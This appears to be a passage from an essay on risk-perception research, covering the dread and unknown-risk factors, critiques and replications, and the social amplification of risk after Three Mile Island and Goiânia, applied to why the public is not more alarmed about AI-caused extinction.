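Fischhoff and colleagues averaged the participants' ratings to get one number for each activity on each scale. They calculated how closely each pair of scales moved together across the 30 activities. For instance, activities that people rated as voluntary also tended to get high ratings for control. When many scales are correlated like this, factor analysis can replace them with a few underlying dimensions, or factors.

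The ratings in the next table are invented to show how this works. A higher number always means more of the quality named at the top.

| Invented hazard | Fatal | Uncontrollable | Catastrophic | Average of these three | New | Unknown to those exposed | Delayed | Average of these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 7 | 6 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 6 | 5 | **6** |
| Dam | 5 | 6 | 7 | **6** | 1 | 2 | 3 | **2** |
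| Food dye | 1 | 2 | 3 | **2** | 5 | 6 | 7 | **6** |
| Bicycle | 3 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | **2** |

The ratings for fatal, uncontrollable and catastrophic rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. So do those for new, unknown and delayed. But the correlation between any scale in the first group and any in the second is between −0.2 and 0.2. Knowing that a hazard is often fatal therefore helps to predict whether people think it uncontrollable, but is little help in predicting whether they think it new. The averages of the two groups keep about 87% of the variation in the six scales.

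They also place each hazard on a map. Dread runs from left to right and the unknown from bottom to top, with the midpoint of 4 at the centre. The reactor lies two steps right and two up, the dam two right and two down, the food dye two left and two up, and the bicycle two left and two down. A real factor analysis weights each scale by its loading, which is its correlation with the dimension, instead of weighting them all equally.

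The 1978 results were less clear-cut. The first factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the nine scales and the second for 21%. Newness, involuntariness, lack of control and lack of knowledge all loaded heavily on the first, while the likelihood of death loaded most heavily on the second. Dread loaded on both, at 0.67 and 0.60. The researchers called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" became standard later.

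Later studies put lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits under dread risk, and the impossibility of observing a hazard under unknown risk. Some also put involuntariness under dread risk. How well extinction by AI fits the description of dread risk therefore depends partly on which study's definition is used.

### The map of hazards

The best-known account of this research is Slovic's *Perception of risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, which maps dozens of hazards by their scores on the two factors, dread and the unknown. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had earlier drawn such a map from ratings of 18 characteristics. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste score high on both factors. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high only on the unknown, coal mining and nerve gas only on dread, and bicycles and power mowers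 score low on both. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* also compares how three lay groups and a group of experts ranked the 30 activities in the original list. In the table, 1 is the riskiest.

| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club members | Experts |
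|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked nuclear power lower, so lay people did not all agree. But the biggest gap was between lay people and experts. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same three psychologists, attributes much of that gap to what each group meant by risk. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately, even though they could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked.

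Lay people were also thinking about the worst case. When the researchers asked how many more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one, almost 40% of respondents gave answers for nuclear power that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths, and the odds against it in any year at about two million to one. The public and the experts therefore disagreed about the facts as well as which facts matter, and calling the difference "dread" can hide that.

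Experts who warn of extinction from AI have no annual deaths to count, so they reason about a worst case, much as the public did with nuclear reactors.

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, a later critique by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, disputes the idea that experts judge risk differently from the public. Sjöberg argues that experts' perceptions have the same structure and level as the public's, except that they rate risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. That might explain some of nuclear engineers' calm. It also makes the company heads who warn about AI look unusual, since they are responsible for managing the risk they warn about.

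### Repeating the study

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the answers of 75 who were paying attention. Two factors again emerged, together accounting for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. People ranked the 30 activities in much the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The dread factor now accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%, and included lack of control and involuntariness.

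Nuclear power was once an outlier on the unknown factor, but by 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 activities. It still had the second-highest perceived risk, behind handguns. People seem to have got used to nuclear power without coming to regard it as safe, so familiarity alone is a doubtful explanation for the lack of alarm about AI. Activities that scored higher on the unknown factor in 2013 also tended to seem less risky. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, activities rated as newer seemed riskier, so the evidence on familiarity is mixed. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* concludes that novelty matters little to perceived risk.

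The replication also found a gap between seeing a danger and wanting something done about it. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average found that risk acceptable. Voters who expect AI to cause extinction but rank other issues first show a similar gap. However, some of the replication's figures are very strange. The participants who had rated risk wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer but would have accepted more risk from pesticides. With only 33 people in that group, the finding needs confirmation.

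In a larger replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 participants to rate 24 activities and technologies, including nine new items related to contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. When they averaged the ratings over all participants, the dimensions of dread and the unknown appeared again, but they found only modest support for the same structure in individuals' answers.

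Every participant rated both risks and benefits, so individual answers also showed how the two were related. People who saw a lot of benefit in something tended to see little risk in it. This inverse relationship was very strong, though it had not appeared in the averages from either 1978 or 2013. If the same holds for AI, people who find a chatbot useful may think AI less dangerous for that reason alone.

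### Why averages make the model look better

Sjöberg's main objection is that the psychometric model explains much less than its maps suggest. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* gives a similar figure and calls the model's apparent power a "statistical illusion" that comes from using averages. Adding a factor for how "unnatural" a risk seems improved the model considerably. According to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, unnaturalness accounts for most of the opposition to nuclear waste sites.

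The 84% in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, which is easy to confuse with this 20%, measures how well two factors summarise the nine scales. The study's equivalent figure for how well those factors predict perceived risk was 60%, which still refers to averages.

Another invented example shows what averaging does. Four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, both for how much they dread each one and for how risky they think it is. Each cell gives the dread rating first and the risk rating second.

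| Rater | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Second | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Third | 4, 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Fourth | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 6 |
| **Average** | **3, 3** | **4, 4** | **5, 5** |

Across the averages in the bottom row, the correlation between dread and perceived risk is 1, so dread explains 100% of the variance. Across the twelve individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.4, so dread explains 16% (0.4 squared). The averages overstate how much dread explains individual ratings because the raters differ in ways unrelated to the link between dread and risk, and averaging cancels out those differences.

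Real data show a similar drop. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people who had rated the 30 activities. Across the activities, the correlation between average dread and average perceived risk was 0.68. Across the people rating a single activity, the correlation averaged 0.19, and was 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. They described this as "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals. So even for nuclear power, the standard example of a dreaded technology, a person's dread was a poor guide to how risky they thought it was.

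Defenders of the model reply that people make careless mistakes and use rating scales differently, and that averaging removes some of this noise. They also argue that a comparison between people can fail even when the theory is true. If everybody rates nuclear power at 7 for dread, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do, though it might be the reason they all think it risky. Gerald Gardner and colleagues therefore looked for people with widely differing opinions, including nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Among these 367 people, they found many of the relationships that had appeared in comparisons between hazards.

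Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, replied more precisely that most studies that stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, which answers a different question. In the invented example, using individual ratings instead of averages lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.4, and then looking only at the four raters of a single hazard lowers it to 0. Bronfman and colleagues separated the two steps in a study in Santiago, Chile, and found that each weakened the model by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the classic factors explain individual participants' ratings better than researchers had thought.

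Sjöberg is right that the averages exaggerate the model's power, but "illusion" is too strong. Averages are the right data for asking why a society fears reactors more than X-rays, or why it worries more about nuclear war than about AI. They are much less useful for explaining why one voter who expects AI to end humanity is alarmed while another is not. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* points out that replications do not remove this limit, because nearly all of them used the same method.

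On the dread scale, participants rated whether people have learned to live with a risk or feel great dread of it. This is close to asking participants whether they consider the risk serious. A high correlation between their answers and perceived risk is therefore not surprising, and it does not show that dread causes people to see a risk as large.

Preset rating scales can also prompt people to express concerns they wouldn't raise on their own, as a list of issues can in a poll. Slovic and colleagues mention a survey by Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell, who let people describe the dangers of industrial sites in their own words. Nobody brought up future generations, although people had shown concern for them in studies that provided a scale for it.

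## How people rate artificial intelligence as a hazard

Extinction by AI has nearly every quality that made people dread nuclear reactors, and it is also new and poorly understood. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review of research, adds that people dread hazards that threaten future generations or are hard to reduce, which also describes AI extinction. The theory of dread therefore predicts strong alarm.

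According to the same review, most people find an annual risk of death unacceptable at about one in a thousand or more, and some evidence suggests that they don't take a risk of one in a million seriously. In June 2023 the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, though this was hardly a considered estimate. It is equivalent to a constant risk of about one in 470 a year for 77 years, which is above the level that most people find unacceptable.

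### Where people place AI

Some rankings put AI near the top. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos had 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries rank 20 major risks by their potential impact on society. AI and big data rose from seventh to second, behind climate change. The 4,345 experts in the survey put AI and big data first. But that category is broad enough to cover lost jobs and the misuse of personal data, so people could rank it high without thinking of extinction.

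The largest set of psychometric ratings is the Basel Risk Norms, which Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) published in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. It covers 1,004 items, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on nine scales much like those of 1978. Each person rated only some of the items, so each item received about 150 risk ratings and 47 ratings on each scale. The article analyses all the items together and does not list the ratings for AI or nuclear energy, so it does not show which of the two people dread more. The researchers finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

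The norms cover a much wider range of hazards, and two dimensions again captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales. The first accounted for most of it and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Ratings of how new and how unknown a hazard was were associated with this dimension at least as strongly as with the second. Dread and the unknown are therefore less separate than the classic map suggests, and AI's novelty may not be a separate source of alarm.

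Hussain and colleagues also used free associations, the words people think of when they see another word, to predict perceived risk. These explained 75% of the variation in average risk, compared with 82% for the nine scales, and the two together explained 91%. How risky something seems on average therefore depends closely on what its name brings to mind. "Artificial intelligence" might bring to mind a homework helper or a film robot, either of which would be very different from what the signatories of the 2023 statement had in mind.

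### Extinction among 71 possible futures

A better test is to describe the catastrophe and ask people to rate it, as Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 Germans, chosen to resemble the population, and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany or the Netherlands. Each person judged 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each statement was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true.

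The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100. About 230 members of the public but only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the experts' averages are rough.

| Statement | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Value, public | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 | −66.1 | −92.1 |
| AI supervises our private life | 55.6 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | −50.6 | −66.7 |
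| AI decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 24.5 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 | −45.5 | −21.8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 | −43.4 | −80.8 |
| AI decides who gets an important loan | 35.7 | 68.1 | 42.1 | 29.0 | −32.9 | −17.4 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | 25.9 | −21.6 | 39.8 | 17.6 | −43.5 | −47.9 |
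| AI supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39.4 | 87.4 | 2.3 | −34.5 | 17.6 | 59.8 |
| **Average of all 71 statements** | **12.7** | **25.2** | **34.7** | **19.3** | **−19.7** | **−4.0** |

The public rated AI destroying humanity about as risky for themselves as AI deciding who gets a loan. Of the 71 statements, 27 were rated riskier than extinction, including AI writing the news and AI running companies. People may have given extinction a lower risk rating because they thought it unlikely, although likelihood and risk were barely related across all the statements.

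Low likelihood cannot explain the ratings of value, because the researchers told people to assume that the statement came true when they rated it. People still rated the end of humanity no worse than loneliness. Careless answers pull an average towards zero, but if everyone else had given the lowest possible score, more than half of the respondents would have had to answer at random to produce an average of −43. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey.

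Most respondents probably weren't picturing everyone's death. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that short statements capture people's feelings about AI more than careful thought about outcomes. Someone rating 15 of them may react mainly to the word "AI" and give similar answers whatever each one describes. Consistent with this, the public's ratings were closer together than the experts'. If that is what happened, a three-word description of a catastrophe isn't enough to make people dread it.

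The experts were less worried than the public, as they had been about nuclear power. They saw less risk and more benefit in AI overall, and were far more confident that it would not destroy humanity within ten years. They were not a sample of the people who signed the 2023 statement, and some had only basic knowledge of AI. Still, a German who asked researchers at a local university about extinction might well be reassured.

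### Judging the product instead of the catastrophe

People may not be alarmed because they judge the AI they know. They choose to use a chatbot, find it useful and come to no obvious harm. The German ratings partly fit this explanation, since people put AI as a helper near the middle of the risk scale and AI that humans cannot control far above it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, also found that people worry mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control, and less often about catastrophe. Even unease about control can concern household products, such as the smart locks and emotion-detecting devices that made people uncomfortable in a 2020 survey covered by the review.

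The affect heuristic could explain why liking a product makes the technology behind it seem safe. People using this heuristic judge both risk and benefit by one overall feeling. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* describes this as easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when a question is complex. Dangerous technologies are often useful, because people have little reason to keep one that is dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to think that the more useful something is, the safer it is.

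In *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, Finucane and Alhakami tested this explanation with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They gave people information meant to make them feel better or worse about a technology, then looked at how those people judged its risks and benefits. People who learned of greater benefits judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. In a related experiment, people who had to answer quickly linked high benefit with low risk more strongly, as one would expect if they were relying on feeling.

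In *Risky therefore not beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the information experiment in two larger studies. They confirmed the overall pattern for three technologies, except that people who learned that a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier. This exception barely weakens the explanation for AI, which depends on high benefits making a technology seem safer.

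In Germany, members of the public who on average rated AI as more useful also rated it as less risky, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the experts the correlation was −0.30, perhaps because they judged risk and benefit more independently. These correlations don't show that feeling came first, since someone with good reasons to think AI both useless and dangerous would give the same answers. Perceived usefulness had about twice as much influence as perceived risk on the public's overall opinion of AI, and about three times as much on the experts'.

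The affect heuristic calms only people who like AI, so it can't explain why a wary public isn't more alarmed about extinction. On average, the German public saw AI's possible futures as negative and slightly less than useful. By the same heuristic, people who dislike AI should find it more dangerous, which may be one reason so many tell pollsters that extinction is likely. But wary people may have other dangers from AI in mind. The German public gave its three highest risk ratings to criminal misuse, surveillance of private life and AI determining warfare.

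### Does using AI calm people?

Studies disagree on whether people who are more familiar with AI see less risk in it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of many studies by Krieger and colleagues, which found that people familiar with single-purpose AI saw less risk in it. Germans who felt better prepared to deal with AI also saw less risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.175) and explained only about 3% of the differences between people. The paper also cites Lee and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as more risky.

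People who used AI more were more worried that it would cause human extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

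Age could account for much of the gap. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and younger people probably used AI more. The nuclear comparison doesn't rule this out, because concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age. But even if every frequent user had been under 30, age alone would predict concern among only about 60% of them, and some frequent users must have been older. Something else probably contributed, though a poll of 1,000 people is too small to measure its effect precisely.

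The German study found the opposite relationship between age and perceived risk, with older people seeing AI as riskier. The two countries may differ, but the studies also asked different questions. An older person may distrust AI in medicine and at work yet regard extinction as science fiction. Familiarity could then reduce people's general unease about AI without reducing their worry about extinction.

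Using AI might raise concern by showing people how capable it is, or people who follow AI news might be more likely both to try the tools and to hear the warnings. A hypothetical example shows that attention alone could produce nearly the gap YouGov found. Suppose 200 people follow AI closely, of whom 160 use it often and 40 never do, while 400 people pay little attention, of whom 40 use it often and 360 never do. Suppose also that 70% of the first group and 35% of the second are concerned about extinction, whether or not they use AI. Then 63% of frequent users and about 39% of those who never use AI are concerned, even though using it has no effect on concern.

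By 2026 many more people had tried AI, and daily users were about as worried as everyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Half were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of the others were worried. The question was about AI in general, so it does not show that frequent users had become less concerned about extinction since 2023.

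Using AI could still affect how much people worry about it, even though daily users and others differ only slightly. Worry can keep people away from AI, which would leave calmer people among its users. In a 2018 British survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 29% said they would avoid AI because they feared it might replace them at work. Employers may have the opposite effect on the figures by making worried people use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, so for many people it is hardly a voluntary risk any more.

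Polls show little sign that using AI either calms or alarms the public as a whole. Between November 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. If use had a large effect, general concern should have changed noticeably, but it hardly moved in Pew's yearly polls, though opposite effects could have cancelled out. Researchers could test this more firmly by following the same people as they start to use AI, or by giving randomly chosen people access.

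People who feel familiar with AI also do not necessarily know more about it. Rutgers found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users were also not much less worried.

### Control over a chatbot, its makers and the government

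Researchers usually measure controllability by asking whether the person exposed to a risk can control it. A chatbot seems controllable because the user can ignore its advice or close the window, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system has no such choice. German respondents saw far more risk in AI making hiring decisions (58.0) or administering justice (64.6) than in AI as a personal helper (2.3), even though similar software might do all three.

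Americans draw a similar distinction between letting AI assist with decisions and letting it make them. Fewer than one in ten told Rutgers that they would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. People evidently don't conclude that AI is safe to put in charge just because they can switch off a chatbot.

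On average, the German public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years, but leaned against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Different random groups rated the two statements, so it is unknown how many people held both views. Still, many people seem to accept the experts' argument that humans could lose control of AI without accepting that this would kill everyone. If so, repeating that AI may become uncontrollable will do little to make them fear extinction unless they are also given a reason to think that an uncontrolled AI would be deadly.

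People have even less control over the companies that build AI. Participants in a British study by Cave and colleagues, described in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, felt powerless over AI's development and thought companies and governments were driving it. People who feel powerless may become angry instead of acting. In Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026. The survey summary does not specify whom they were angry with.

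Governments could control those companies. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, including 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to encourage innovation. But the Quinnipiac and YouGov polls from earlier in 2026 had found little confidence that the government would regulate AI enough or that politicians would use technology responsibly.

People's confidence in AI may also depend on who is in power. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence remained at 46%. Members of both parties had seen the same improvements in AI, so the reversal probably reflects the change of government in January 2025 and AI companies' relations with the new administration more than changes in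 AI itself.

AXA found a similar gap between what people think possible and what they expect from the authorities. Across its 19 countries, 85% of the public believed that the risks they worried about most were at least partly preventable, but only 30% thought the authorities were well prepared for climate change. If people see AI the same way, they might believe that someone could prevent a catastrophe but doubt that anyone will. A voter who feels that way may give AI as low a priority as one who trusts the government to deal with it. A pollster could tell these two voters apart only by asking people who expect extinction whether anyone can prevent it and whether anyone will.

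## Three Mile Island, Goiânia and the social amplification of risk

Rating scales record what people think of a hazard when a researcher asks, but they can't show how a whole city comes to fear something within days, as happened in Goiânia, Brazil, after the 1987 caesium accident. That accident killed four people. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, probably killed nobody. Most of the damage from both accidents came from how people reacted.

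### A meltdown without detectable casualties

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators didn't know this and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

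According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Several official and academic investigations found negligible effects on health. Some later studies found higher cancer rates nearby and others did not, and a causal link is hard to prove or rule out.

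Yet Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that few accidents in American history had harmed society as much as Three Mile Island. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, increased opposition to nuclear power and led reactors elsewhere in the world to run less. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about a billion dollars. The accident also hastened a decline in reactor building that had already begun.

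Some of the reaction to Three Mile Island was useful. The NRC revamped operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and considers American reactors much safer as a result. But the reaction may also have added to the danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

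### Glowing powder in Goiânia

On 13 September 1987, two people looking for scrap took part of a radiotherapy machine from a disused clinic in Goiânia. A junkyard owner bought it and noticed that the material inside, caesium-137, glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. The anthropologist John Petterson, who visited the city twice in the following months, writes that witnesses compared the material to carnival glitter (*The Reality of Perception*, 1988). Children spread it on their skin. No doctor recognised the radiation sickness until 28 September. Twenty people went to hospital and four died, including a six-year-old girl.

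Once the news was out, people queued at a stadium to be scanned for radioactive contamination. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources* counts more than 112,000 of them, and Petterson counts 125,000, in a city of about a million. The scans found 249 contaminated people, or about one in 450 on the agency's figures. The queue is a good measure of alarm because people gave up working hours or a weekend to join it, even though the authorities had tried to discourage them from coming. Of the first 60,000 people scanned, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or other symptoms of stress or allergy, and none of them was contaminated.

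The fear spread well beyond the city. Within two weeks the wholesale value of farm produce from the state of Goiás fell by half, though the major crops grew outside Goiânia and nobody had found caesium in them. Prices of textiles and other manufactured goods fell by about 40%. Hotels in other cities turned Goiânia's residents away, some airline pilots refused to carry them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates stating that they were uncontaminated. The state of Rio de Janeiro, one of the largest users of nuclear materials in Brazil, quickly banned the burial of nuclear waste on its territory.

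Fear was only part of the reason for this. Petterson found that competing states had exaggerated the accident to force down Goiás's prices. A trader who didn't think Goiás rice was dangerous could still refuse it because customers might think so. And a shopper who can buy the same rice from another state loses almost nothing by avoiding even a tiny risk. Prices can therefore collapse when many people are each only slightly worried.

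The research also had a sponsor with a stake in its findings. The State of Nevada NWPO's *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988) was part of research on the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, which Nevada did not want. The same state office helped to pay for the 1988 article on social amplification. Evidence that a minor accident could wreck a state's economy helped Nevada's case against the store. However, the number of people who queued in the stadium doesn't depend on Petterson's work, since the International Atomic Energy Agency reports nearly the same figure.

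The toll of four deaths also leaves out some of the physical harm. The Brasilians, a bilingual newspaper, reported that more than 100 victims gathered at a commemoration, most of them still suffering from after-effects, and that a retired clean-up worker complained that the government had abandoned them.

### How a risk grows as people pass it on

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have large consequences. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some parts, weakens others and passes on the result.

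The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. People learn of it directly or, far more often, from someone else. Someone reporting on a factory may state how much of a chemical it emits each day, but also infer that the emissions threaten health, judge that they exceed the legal limit, and evoke an image such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing such symbols is the most powerful way to change a message.

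The message then passes through what they call amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, news media, campaign groups, and people's own friends and colleagues. Each station selects parts of the message, interprets them and passes on a new version. Selection can start before journalists hear anything. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on food and drinking water, which the public was worried about, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The public therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air. In Goiânia, even the clean-up crews acted as stations. According to the IAEA, residents judged whether their houses were clean by whether the workers would accept a glass of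 water or a coffee.

Four properties of information affect how much it amplifies a risk: its volume, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations it carries. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, dramatic reports warned that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Heavy coverage can raise fear even when it is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out an alarming message. Private conversation can also raise fear. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk grew in the retelling.

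In the second stage, people use mental shortcuts and their own values to judge how serious the matter is, political groups take sides, and stigma leads people to avoid places linked to the hazard. These responses have consequences that other people respond to, so the effects spread. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than a quarter.

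### What an accident tells people

A train crash that kills many people may cause little public concern, while a small reactor accident causes a great deal. Kasperson and colleagues attribute this to signal value, which depends on what an event seems to reveal about the future. People already know roughly how dangerous trains are, but a mishap in a system they don't understand suggests that the people in charge don't understand it either and that worse may follow.

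This can be sound reasoning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the nuclear industry expects one serious accident in every 10,000 reactor-years (total years of operation across all reactors), and its critics expect one in every 500. After 500 reactor-years, the chance that at least one accident has happened is about 5% if the industry is right and 63% if the critics are, or about 13 times higher. Someone who had given the critics a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 59% after an accident, even if it killed nobody. A train crash would barely change anyone's estimate of the danger of trains, because there was no such disagreement about them.

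Freudenburg and Pastor (1992), in *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, reject the idea that ignorance explained the public's turn against nuclear power. Nearly five million people saw the US Atomic Energy Commission's exhibits and demonstrations in 1967 alone, and some of the steepest falls in support came after news of events such as Three Mile Island. Freudenburg and Pastor also cite a later check of the Reactor Safety Study against the record of working reactors, in which all the observed values fell outside the study's 90% confidence bands.

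Signals do not have to be accidents. The first two columns below give four examples from Kasperson and colleagues' 1988 list, and the third gives the nearest AI equivalent from 2023.

| Event | What people may conclude | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report that CFC gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | Researchers and company heads sign the extinction statement |
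| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risk | Hinton leaves Google to speak freely |
| Scientists dispute the validity of a study | The experts do not understand the hazard | LeCun dismisses a danger that Hinton and Bengio fear |
| Chemicals spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | No comparable event |

AI had three of the four signals, and public concern hardly changed. Only the missing signal shows people a failure of control instead of reporting someone's opinion about it. Four examples are too few to prove that this difference was decisive, but it fits the account of signal value. Everyday chatbot mistakes can't replace the missing signal, because people expect them whether or not they fear AI. Even harmful mistakes are therefore not evidence for either side about extinction.

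The dispute among scientists may even have lowered public concern. Kasperson and colleagues expect expert disagreement to raise concern when the public already fears the risk, and few people were alarmed about AI.

### Hazards that stay hidden

Kasperson and colleagues give these examples of attenuation, the opposite process: radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen found in peanut butter. They consider some attenuation indispensable because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk they meet in a day.

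The risk from the caesium in Goiânia was attenuated before it was amplified. The clinic's owners moved out around the end of 1985 and left the machine behind without telling the licensing authority, although their licence required them to. It remained there for nearly two years. The powder did its worst harm while people were admiring it, and they panicked only after a doctor and a physicist had identified it. Expert testimony therefore caused alarm within days. But the experts in Goiânia could point to people who were already dying, and anyone who doubted them could be checked for contamination with a detector. Those who warn of extinction from AI have no such victims to point to and no instrument that can detect the danger.

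*The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* (Kasperson and Kasperson, 1996) argues that the way institutions process a risk greatly shapes its effects on society. The Kaspersons distinguish five kinds of hidden hazard, each of which goes unnoticed for its own reason.

Global elusive hazards cross borders, build up slowly and do harm long after their cause, so no country sees the whole of them. Extinction from AI would be global, and no government could prevent it alone. But there is no damage building up slowly that better monitoring would reveal, as there is with a pollutant.

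Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values and assumptions lead people to play down the harm or exaggerate the benefits. This category fits AI better, because someone who believes that technical progress is good in itself, or that the country must stay ahead of its rivals, has a reason to ignore the danger. But it fits companies and governments better than the public, since most Americans in the 2026 Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI.

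Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society, so those at its centre don't notice them. Some present harms from AI may be marginal hazards, but extinction would not be, because it would kill the powerful along with everyone else.

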